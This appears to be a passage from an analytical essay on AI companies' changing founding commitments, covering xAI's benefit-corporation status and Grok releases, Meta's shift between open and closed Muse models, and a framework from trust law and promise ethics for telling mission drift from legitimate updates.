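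Musk's lawyers later added openness to the account of xAI's founding. In late 2024, when they asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for an injunction against OpenAI, they said he had started xAI to "effectuate his longstanding commitments to open-source AI". Six months later one of them, Marc Toberoff, said instead that xAI was founded "to help accelerate scientific research via AI".

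The lawyers may well have been right about Musk's motives. In February 2023, weeks before he registered xAI, he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had become a closed-source company bent on profit. But his motives were not a promise by xAI, which made no commitment to openness in its own early texts. Someone who accuses xAI of abandoning a founding purpose of open source is relying on a description that Musk's side wrote while suing a competitor over the same issue.

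xAI had made one formal commitment, its legal status, and it gave that up without an announcement. By May 2024 it was no longer a benefit corporation, according to Nevada state records that CNBC found and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised. Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding aims less than three months earlier.

Musk's lawyers kept calling xAI a public benefit corporation after it had stopped being one. Judge Gonzalez Rogers repeated the description in her March 2025 order when she summarised their motion, writing that Musk had started xAI, "a public benefit corporation". This was accurate about 2023, and she had no reason to check whether it was still true. Toberoff's use of the description in May 2025, a year after the change, is harder to defend. According to CNBC, he seemed not to know that xAI's status had changed.

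xAI's public-benefit status had never given outsiders much power over the company, and its stated purpose was too vague to force the release of a model. But the public did lose a source of information when the status ended. The Decoder reported that Nevada law had required xAI to get an outside assessment of its social impact every year and publish the results. Such a report would have been useful to a company that wanted to show it was keeping to a public purpose, particularly while its founder, Elon Musk, was in court over OpenAI's mission.

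### The Grok releases and the SpaceX merger

xAI released the weights of Grok-1, its first large model, on 17 March 2024. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. This came 17 days after Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI. The timing suggests that he wanted to be seen practising what he demanded of OpenAI, though he might have released the model anyway.

In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model the year before, while it was selling Grok 4. xAI's own licence forbids using Grok 2.5 to train other models. Musk had said that xAI would generally open the previous version once the next was fully out, and he said it would open Grok 3 in about six months.

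Under this policy, xAI releases a model's weights only after the model has lost most of its commercial value. Researchers and small companies still benefit, since they can study and run old models without asking permission. But the public has no access to the weights of xAI's strongest model, and Musk complained about the same thing at OpenAI. The same month xAI released Grok 2.5, OpenAI published two open-weight models under the more permissive Apache licence.

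SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and Musk justified the merger largely by plans for data centres in orbit. Nine days after the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that half of xAI's founding team had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led its research and safety work. xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, so its directors did not have to consider the public benefit before they agreed to the merger.

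### Zuckerberg's reasons for open source

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, to accompany a new version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. He argued that open-source AI served both Meta's interests and everyone's.

Meta needed the best technology for its services and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system "where they can restrict what we build", as quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Zuckerberg compared AI to operating systems, where the freely shared Linux had beaten the closed versions of Unix because so many outside programmers improved it. Meta wanted the same for Llama, so it needed other companies to use it too. It could also afford to give Llama away, since selling access to models wasn't its business.

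Mark Zuckerberg argued that open source would serve the public interest by spreading the benefits of AI and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. He called it "necessary for a positive AI future".

In the first argument, openness is a means to Meta's independence, so Meta would need it less once it could build a competitive model by itself. In the second, openness is a means to spreading power, which remains a reason for it even if Meta's business changes. The second argument also makes a much stronger claim, because the word "necessary" implies that nothing else would achieve this. Meta's later decisions fit the first argument better.

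Zuckerberg's promises of openness were conditional. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not open a model if its abilities changed in some way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he gave a similar caution in a public letter about "personal superintelligence", an AI far beyond human ability that would serve each user's own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to the text in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). He still said the aim was to empower people, but Meta would now decide case by case what to open. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases.

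A serious argument for that caution is that Meta can correct or shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Sutskever made a related point to Musk in 2016, when he argued that OpenAI should share less as AI became more powerful.

### The closed Muse models and the reaction

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing its weights. Outsiders could use the model through Meta's AI site, or through an API if Meta invited them.

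Developers turned to the 2024 essay within days. The blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) quoted Zuckerberg's warning that if Meta were Llama's only user, it would "fare no better than the closed variants of Unix", and argued that Meta had now built exactly what he had called a strategic mistake. The quotation is well chosen, but because it is a business forecast, it shows that Zuckerberg changed his mind, or at least his strategy, and not that he broke a promise.

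Developers who had built products on Llama had a stronger complaint, because they had invested on the understanding that better versions would keep coming. *Life After Llama* reported that many were worried. But they could keep running the Llama models they already had, which customers of a closed model can't do if its owner withdraws it. The software engineer Osmani wrote that for many people the change "landed as a loss". He understood the decision but hoped Meta would reconsider it.

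By July, one premise of the 2024 essay no longer held. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 at low prices and that Zuckerberg had attacked the "very high margins" of other labs. Opening a model would now give competitors something Meta was charging for. Meta could claim that cheap access also serves the public interest, since it spreads AI to more people. But users of a paid service depend on the company that runs it, and Zuckerberg's 2024 argument was largely about avoiding that kind of dependence.

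According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 at less than a twelfth of the standard price to developers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers.

### Meta's reply and the return of open weights

Meta first answered its critics on the day it released Muse Spark, when Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). He gave a fuller answer on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay published by Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. He called open source an important force for "empowering people and preventing centralization" and wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon", "[n]ow that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running".

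"Resume" implies that Meta had stopped, and "some" leaves it free to choose which models to open. Zuckerberg's explanation for resuming, that a new department had settled in, also fits oddly with Meta's caution in 2025. If Meta had closed its models because they were dangerous, it should have reopened them because it had found a way to make them safe. The mismatch makes it more likely that Meta closed Muse Spark for business reasons, such as wanting to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic first.

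Zuckerberg also appealed to Meta's original mission. He wrote that it had focused "since our founding" on "putting power in people's hands", and contrasted this with labs that build AI mainly for companies and governments. Facebook's mission for years was to give people the power to share and make the world "more open and connected", which gives him some support, but "open" there meant people telling each other more about their lives. The mission he cited is broad enough to cover a social network, a free model and a paid one, so it can't settle whether Meta has to release its weights.

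Commentators saw commercial motives for Meta's return to open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling short of its rivals and to gain a political argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to businesses that wanted control of their models as the cost of running AI rose. European law offered less of an incentive. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

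Meta has since offered the Muse models on very different terms.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed; Meta's AI site and an invitation-only interface |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed; paid access |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By early August | Closed; paid access, with a discount for sharing data |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 2 September | Closed; Meta would not say whether it would release the weights |
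| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open weights under Meta's own licence |

Muse Glimmer is a small model that can run on a laptop. Its Apache licence gives users more freedom than Meta ever gave them with Llama, which the largest technology companies could not use without permission. Muse Spark Open is far bigger, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version and says it met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework, which is the kind of reason the 2025 letter had led people to expect.

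Its licence is less generous. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that companies deploying the model need a separate agreement with Meta if they earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business. Many firms outside the technology industry would exceed that limit, which comes to $240 million a year. Llama's limit was 700 million monthly users, which only a few very large companies reach. Developers must also display "Built with Muse" on their products and accept a list of forbidden uses, so by the strict definition the model isn't open source. Meta applies the terms to the model's outputs too, and Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Developers may use the model freely for research and applications inside their own companies.

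Lambert doubts that Meta will enforce the terms except against flagrant violations, and he calls the model the strongest American open-weight release by some margin. It was weaker than the best Chinese open models. Three days earlier, Meta had released its most capable models, the Muse Wonder pair, and kept both closed. By late 2026, Meta was again releasing models that developers could build on, but like xAI, it was not opening its best ones.

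### What an accuser's own conduct proves

Answering an accusation by pointing out that the accuser does the same thing is called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and logicians usually class it as a fallacy. A man who evades tax can still be right that his neighbour evades it. Whether OpenAI broke a promise of openness likewise depends on what OpenAI promised and did. Whether xAI opens its own models doesn't change that, or the content of the emails of 2015 to 2017.

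Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business for years, applied this principle to Zuckerberg. On the day his August essay came out, the group called it self-serving and full of "ridiculous claims" but agreed with it about open-source AI (Fight for the Future, 2026). The group's lawyer, Matt Lane, said Zuckerberg was right about the dangers of centralisation, but suspected that Meta would use free models to win the market and then tie the public to products it controls.

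Lane accepted Zuckerberg's argument but not Meta as the solution. If everyone ran AI designed by Meta, Lane said, "then we will have lost", even if it was fully open source. An accuser's conduct matters most when judging whether the accuser is the right alternative. The same distinction applies to Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI's assets in 2025. Someone could believe everything he alleged about the nonprofit and still not want the owner of a closed competitor to have OpenAI's technology.

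An accuser's conduct can also be evidence when his accusation depends on his own account of what he wanted. Musk said open source was one of the terms on which he gave OpenAI money. He did not write openness into xAI's purpose or openly release its newest models, which might suggest that openness mattered less to him than he claimed. But he founded xAI more than five years after most of his gifts, and his priorities may have changed. His "Yup" to Sutskever in January 2016 is much better evidence, since he wrote it while he was still funding OpenAI.

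At the trial, OpenAI mostly used Musk's rival business to attack his motives. Those motives are a reason to check his claims more carefully and look for evidence he left out, but they can't substitute for checking the claims, because a competitor also has every reason to look for real wrongdoing.

Gonzalez Rogers was right to see irony in Musk's complaint, since xAI is also a for-profit company. If Musk answers that nobody can afford to develop frontier AI without investors, he concedes Altman's main defence. But the charge of a double standard often overlooks a difference between the two cases. Musk's legal claim rested on his donations to OpenAI, whereas xAI took investors' money from the start, so it doesn't betray any donors by seeking a profit.

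Benefit corporation status is a better parallel. OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a legal duty to the public, and both altered it. OpenAI did so after months of public argument and negotiations with two attorneys general, while xAI did so in a state filing that wasn't widely noticed for more than a year. Musk therefore seems to have held OpenAI to a standard of openness about its structure that his own company didn't meet. His lawyers might answer that he and xAI are legally separate, and when Gonzalez Rogers raised the question in the injunction case, they confirmed that they weren't arguing otherwise. That separation matters for deciding who can sue, but outside court it is a poor excuse for a founder who controls the company.

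## What the cases share and how to tell drift from a legitimate update

Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its founding promises and later faced a similar accusation over xAI. Reversals like this are common because a founding sentence can usually support both sides. In November 2023 the directors who fired Altman said they were serving OpenAI's mission, and the employees who wanted him back said the directors had undermined it. In 2025 OpenAI and the Not for Private Gain campaigners both appealed to the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity but disagreed about whether it allowed the nonprofit to give up control.

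Accusers usually cite the most specific early text they can find, and defenders the most general one. Musk relied on open source and the nonprofit form, Alex Turner on Google's list of banned applications, and Anthropic's critics on the words "We commit to pause". In response, OpenAI said its mission had never changed, Hassabis said benefits must outweigh harms, and Zuckerberg said Meta had always put power in people's hands.

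Both habits make sense, since outsiders can often see when a company has broken a specific promise, while a general one is almost impossible to break. But a quotation that suits one side so well is poor evidence of what mattered most to the people who wrote the text. The pattern also has exceptions. OpenAI's best reply to Musk was a specific email in which Sutskever proposed sharing less and Musk agreed. Toner relied on the broadest form of the mission when she argued that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with it.

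### Who made the appeals and what they obtained

| Speaker | Use of the founding text | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | To present a change as serving the mission, to justify founders' control, or (OpenAI's 2023 board) to fire a chief executive | Most changes went ahead; OpenAI gave up its first restructuring plan, and the 2023 board had to rehire Altman |
| Employees | To stop a contract, bring back a chief executive or explain a resignation | Google left Project Maven in 2018 and OpenAI rehired Altman in 2023; later protests did not stop Google's Pentagon deal |
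| Rivals | To discredit a competitor or recommend their own products | Publicity, but no clear change at the competitor |
| Campaigners | To persuade public officials to act | OpenAI's nonprofit kept control, on terms that two states negotiated |
| Litigants | To obtain damages or a court order | Musk lost because he sued too late; Florida and California have sued without a judgment so far |

Campaigners obtained the most in these cases, but they needed two attorneys general to do it. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, it credited civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general's offices, according to Lawfare. Outsiders can't tell how much the campaign contributed, because the two offices might have objected without it.

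Musk had a claim of his own but sued too late. Fortune reported that he had asked for $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. Winning would therefore not have paid him directly, though it would have badly hurt a competitor.

Legal power did not always decide the outcome. OpenAI's directors had clear authority to fire Altman but had to take him back because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Google's employees had no legal power in 2018, but they had enough support inside the company to end its work on Project Maven. In each of these cases the founding text gave people a reason to act, and the outcome depended on what they could withhold.

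None of the companies clearly reversed a decision just because someone quoted its earlier statements. Meta came closest when it resumed releasing open weights four months after developers quoted Zuckerberg's 2024 essay against him, but commentators attributed the change to commercial motives.

### Seven questions to ask about a change

Success is a poor guide to whether an appeal was justified, since a strong case can come too late and a weak one can have 700 employees behind it. A fairer test is to ask the same questions about every change:

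1. Which text changed, and did it bind anyone?
2. Was the changed item an end or a means when the company wrote it?
3. Did the people entitled to change it do so, by a procedure stated in advance?
4. Did they announce the change and give reasons?
5. Would the people who gave money, work or trust because of the old words have accepted those reasons beforehand?
6. Who gained?
7. Is what replaced the old words at least as easy to check?

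The questions about ends and procedure come from trust law. Under a doctrine called equitable deviation, judges can let a trustee change how a charity carries out a gift. For example, a Pennsylvania court let the Barnes Foundation move its paintings to Philadelphia, although its founder had ordered that they stay where he hung them.

Changing a gift's purpose is harder and comes under a separate doctrine, cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The New York Community Trust (2013) notes that lawyers sometimes call it the "doctrine of changed circumstances", and that nonprofit corporations usually face slightly different rules.

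The question about acceptance comes from the philosophy of promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over what the promiser does. If that is right, only the recipient can release the promiser, and a company can't release itself by deciding that its reasons are good. A lab that has made a promise to the public can't ask everyone to release it, so the nearest substitute is to ask what those people would have accepted.

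In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Sidgwick considered what a promise requires when circumstances change and the person it was made to has died or can't be reached. He thought most people would try to carry out what that person would have intended, but he warned that this makes the obligation very vague. The same warning applies here. The word "beforehand" removes one source of error, because employees who joined for the mission may own valuable shares by the time it changes.

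### Five changes compared

| Question | OpenAI's capped profit, 2019 | OpenAI's dropped promise of openness, from 2018 | OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Google's principles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the text bind? | Unclear | Weakly | Yes | No | No |
| End or means? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Means | Neither; a limit |
| Right people and procedure? | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Right people, but no stated procedure |
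| Announced with reasons? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Acceptable beforehand? | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Who gained? | OpenAI; investors and staff, up to the caps | OpenAI | Investors and staff; perhaps the nonprofit | Anthropic | Google |
| As easy to check? | Slightly less | No | Partly | Partly | No |

The capped-profit company OpenAI created in 2019 comes closest to a legitimate update. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which was binding, ruled out private gain, but no court has decided whether capped returns for investors violated it. It is unclear whether working without investors was part of the founders' goal or only a means to it, because they mentioned freedom from financial return in the sentence that stated the goal.

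On the other hand, OpenAI gave public reasons and kept the nonprofit in charge. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, notes that OpenAI asked investors in its agreements to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Former employees who later opposed the restructuring had accepted this arrangement, so the people who relied on the original wording would probably have accepted the change. Musk says he would not have, but *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 2021. The new rule was only slightly harder to check than the old one. Anyone can see whether a lab has investors, but checking whether their returns have reached a cap requires access to the agreements.

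OpenAI explained in its Charter that it would publish less for safety reasons, and many researchers might have accepted that reason in 2015. But Sutskever had privately described sharing as useful for recruitment, so he seems to have expected some researchers to care about openness itself. OpenAI had also told the tax authority that sharing research was central to its mission, which makes it hard to call openness only a means to an end.

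The binding text changed as well. The 2015 certificate said OpenAI would seek to "open source" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. In the later version that Chan Loui quotes, it will seek to "distribute" it. The first wording never required much, and a free chatbot would satisfy the second. The board probably approved the changes to both the certificate and the tax return, but OpenAI gave no public reason when it deleted the promise to share from the return. It could defend publishing less as an update, but it did not make the deletion openly. The replacement is also much harder to check, because it is easier to see whether a lab has published its code than to measure whether its technology has benefited the public.

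The 2025 restructuring is the hardest case to judge. Before OpenAI and the states reached their deal, Chan Loui said OpenAI's position was that only its activities would change, while the nonprofit would keep benefiting humanity with its share of the profits. She found this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for OpenAI's nonprofit, whose main activity was overseeing the company's development of AGI. Her objection is weaker against the final deal, which let the nonprofit keep its power to appoint the company's directors, but it still applies to the nonprofit's loss of its claim to AGI.

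It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the right procedure, because that depends on whether its charitable purpose changed. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz wrote that a state court typically has to approve such a change. No court approved this deal, but none had to if the purpose stayed the same. It is uncertain, too, whether people who relied on the old structure would have accepted the new one. Twelve former employees objected in court to the original plan, but they did not speak for everyone, and the final deal met some of their objections.

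The new arrangement is in some ways harder to check than the old one. Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, argued that a public benefit corporation's commitments are "public and durable" because they are written into its filed certificate. They are public, but xAI was able to give up its benefit status altogether, so their durability depends on who controls the company. OpenAI would have to notify California before changing its mission, which is an advantage, but the board decides which benefits and harms to report each year, as Ebrahim points out.

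Anthropic followed its own procedure in 2026 and explained itself at length. It is uncertain whether the people who relied on its promise to pause would have accepted its reasons, because many critics agreed that the old policy was unworkable but said they or others had made decisions based on it. Outsiders can now check Anthropic more easily in one way, because it publishes its overall assessment of the risks. But they have less to hold it to. Williams and Freund point out that it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The yearly outside review covers only whether it has followed its main procedures.

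Google did worst on these questions. The ban on weapons was a limit on how Google would pursue its objectives, not an end or a means, so finding a better way to meet the objectives was no reason to drop it. In 2018 Google reserved the right to adapt its approach but set out no procedure for doing so. The reasons Hassabis gave in 2025 supported working with democratic governments better than they supported removing the ban. The thousands of employees who had protested against Project Maven would probably have rejected them. Google replaced the ban with a weighing of benefits against harms, which is much harder to check.

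But Google's low score doesn't prove mission drift, which means a lasting move away from a stated purpose. Google's purpose was to organise the world's information, and the company never defined itself by refusing to make weapons. Breaking a commitment is not always drift, and a company can still drift while following every procedure.

Asking who gained did the least to distinguish the five changes, because each company got more money or more freedom from its own change. Those gains don't prove drift, since legitimate updates can also benefit the people who make them. The question is still useful for deciding how closely to examine the other answers.

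Public announcements need the same caution. Grimes and colleagues argue that an organisation can use an announcement to recast a departure as building on its image, so a good explanation alone doesn't show that a change is legitimate.

### How generally to state a purpose

The answers about ends and means are the least stable, because they depend on how broadly someone states the purpose. Kerr (1975) quotes a description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". Benefiting all of humanity is about as general as a goal can be, so a defender can treat every more specific commitment as a method, including the nonprofit form, openness and eventually safety. An accuser can make the opposite mistake, treating a method as the purpose, and conclude that OpenAI would betray its mission by keeping any code private.

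Keeping the general mission statement therefore proves little. In the *Capitalisn't* podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*, a host asked why anyone should mind OpenAI's plan if the new corporation had the same purpose as the charity. It matters mainly because a charity's directors have a stricter duty to pursue that purpose than the directors of a public benefit corporation do.

Judges have long faced the problem of generality. Traditionally they applied cy pres only if the donor had a "general charitable intent", a wish to do good beyond the exact terms of the gift. Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* describes two gifts that donors had restricted to white people. Georgia courts removed the restriction on a park in Macon, but they treated it as inseparable from the donor's purpose and found no general intent that would let the gift continue without it, so the land went back to the donor's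 heirs. A Maryland court removed the same kind of restriction from a gift to a nursing home and let the home keep the money, because it treated the restriction as separable from the purpose. These cases also show that people are sometimes right to abandon a founder's wishes.

The law has since moved towards the general reading. General charitable intent was one of the traditional requirements, but according to Lopez's *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, the Uniform Trust Code of 2000 turned it into a presumption. Under the code, a model statute that many states have adopted, a court assumes the donor had this intent unless someone shows otherwise.

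Courts still limit how a charity can use a general purpose. The Maine Revised Statutes' *Cy pres*, which uses the model code's wording, requires that a particular purpose become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful before it can be changed. Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) also allows a charitable trust's purpose to be changed only by the routes it lists. Gary adds that a charity may not be able to switch purposes just because it considers the new one more efficient or more beneficial.

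A California dispute shows how strict this can be. A Mrs Buck left a fund for use only in Marin County, an affluent area near San Francisco, and its value then rose enormously. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which administered the fund, asked a court to let it spend money elsewhere. It argued that following the restriction had become "impracticable, inexpedient and inefficient", according to Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*.

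In *The Buck Trust* (1987), the lawyer Dale wrote that the foundation and its attorneys knew the doctrine was narrower than this and hoped to change the law on appeal. For four years the foundation had publicly said it was committed to the will. Nobody appealed, the law stayed as it was, and a new foundation in Marin took over the fund. Holding a charity to its founder's words has a drawback. In this case, spending more of the money in poorer counties might have done more good.

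The same San Francisco Foundation asked California's attorney general in 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. This is compatible with its position in 1984, when it asked a court for permission before departing from the donor's terms.

Cy pres suggests a way to stop a defender from treating every commitment as a mere means to the mission. A company should have to show that it can no longer reasonably keep a specific commitment before it appeals to its general purpose. This is only an analogy for Anthropic and Google, which never held charitable assets, but it is a useful one. Google fails this test because it could have kept its ban on weapons. Anthropic has a good argument about the highest security standards, which RAND considered out of reach, but a weaker one about pausing, which it was always able to do. OpenAI's reason for sharing less, that publishing everything could help someone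 build dangerous AI, also comes fairly close to passing.

OpenAI's need for capital is harder to judge, and again depends on what the purpose was. If it was to build AGI, donations had clearly become inadequate by 2019. Chan Loui and Horwitz replied in 2025 that the purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race, and that investors' dislike of nonprofit control was unlikely to persuade a court that the purpose had become impracticable. They also called impracticability ill-defined and rarely applied, so the legal analogy narrows the argument but doesn't settle it.

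### When competition is a good reason

Nearly every defence in these disputes relies on competitive pressure. OpenAI said it needed as much capital as its rivals, and Anthropic said that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory treats such pressure as a normal cause of change, so it could be used to excuse any change equally well.

Thomas Hobbes proposed a stricter rule in the seventeenth century. Fear can cancel an agreement only if its cause arises after the agreement, because anything that did not stop a person from promising "ought not to be admitted as a hindrance of performing" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). OpenAI's 2019 change does fairly well by this rule, since the cost of computing power had grown far beyond what the founders expected. Anthropic does worse because it already had rivals in 2023 and had written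 an exception for reckless ones, although it could fairly say that governments' lack of interest in regulation was new.

The terms on which OpenAI raised money also weaken its argument for the 2025 restructuring. Late in 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional business, according to Ebrahim, and SoftBank's later investment came with a similar condition. OpenAI accepted a deadline and then gave the need for capital as a reason to meet it, though it could say that no one would have offered such sums on other terms. Tremblay Boire notes that, under resource dependence theory, an organisation should try to reduce its dependence by finding other sources of money, so a company that cites investor pressure should be able to say what it did to avoid it. More money may not help, since Grimes and colleagues expect organisations to change the core of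 their business both when they depend heavily on outsiders and when they have much more than they need.

Hobbes also helps the companies' case when he argues that, where no common power can enforce an agreement, whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". This is close to Anthropic's case against pausing alone. But Hobbes was discussing mutual promises, and Anthropic's competitors had not promised it anything. Anthropic had made its commitment to the public and its own staff, who had not broken their side of a bargain.

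Sidgwick's account is less favourable to the companies than trust law, which makes a means easier to change than an end. He argued that a promiser normally commits to particular means and not to the other person's wider aim, so someone who comes to doubt that the means will work is "not thereby absolved" from the promise. Anthropic's pause was clearly a means of limiting risk, which would excuse the change if the policy was a plan. But if it was a promise, as many readers of a "public commitment" believed, Anthropic owed those people more than a better method of limiting risk.

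Sidgwick allowed one exception, for promises that would harm the person they were made to, such as a promise to hand over poison. Anthropic's argument fits this exception if a careful developer's pause would have made the public less safe. But Sidgwick could not say how far the exception extends when the two sides disagree about what is harmful, and concluded that common sense gives "no clear answer". Nobody has shown how much danger a pause by Anthropic would have added or removed.

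Competition is a more convincing reason for dropping a commitment when the company says what would make it restore that commitment. Anthropic has partly done this by promising to make a significant effort to match any rival's stronger safeguards if it can do so at a comparable cost. OpenAI did not say what would bring back its profit caps, and Google did not say when it would again refuse to work on weapons. If competitive pressure were the whole explanation, both companies should have been able to say when it would end.

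### The limits of the comparison

These disputes are not a representative sample of how AI companies treat their founding aims. They became public because someone noticed a change and had a reason to complain, and in several cases because a lawsuit brought out private documents. If CNBC had not looked at Nevada's records, few people would know that xAI had given up its benefit status. DeepMind's original terms might have lapsed years ago without outsiders knowing. Cases where a founding text worked are even harder to see. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked to delay a release, and the public learned of this mainly because its chair testified at Musk's trial.

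OpenAI accounts for about half of the disputes, but it hasn't necessarily drifted more than the others. It published more promises than most, filed yearly tax returns and went through a trial that exposed its executives' emails and a private journal. Meta and Google published less about what they owed the public, and nobody could compare their conduct with a charity's purpose. Companies that never wrote down a commitment don't appear, although their aims may have changed just as much.

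Critics can quote a precise promise against the company that made it, but a company that promises only to benefit humanity avoids most such criticism. If critics punish only broken promises, they reward companies for making vague ones, which is likely to affect what labs promise. This is close to the mistake Kerr described in 1975, of rewarding one behavior while hoping for another.
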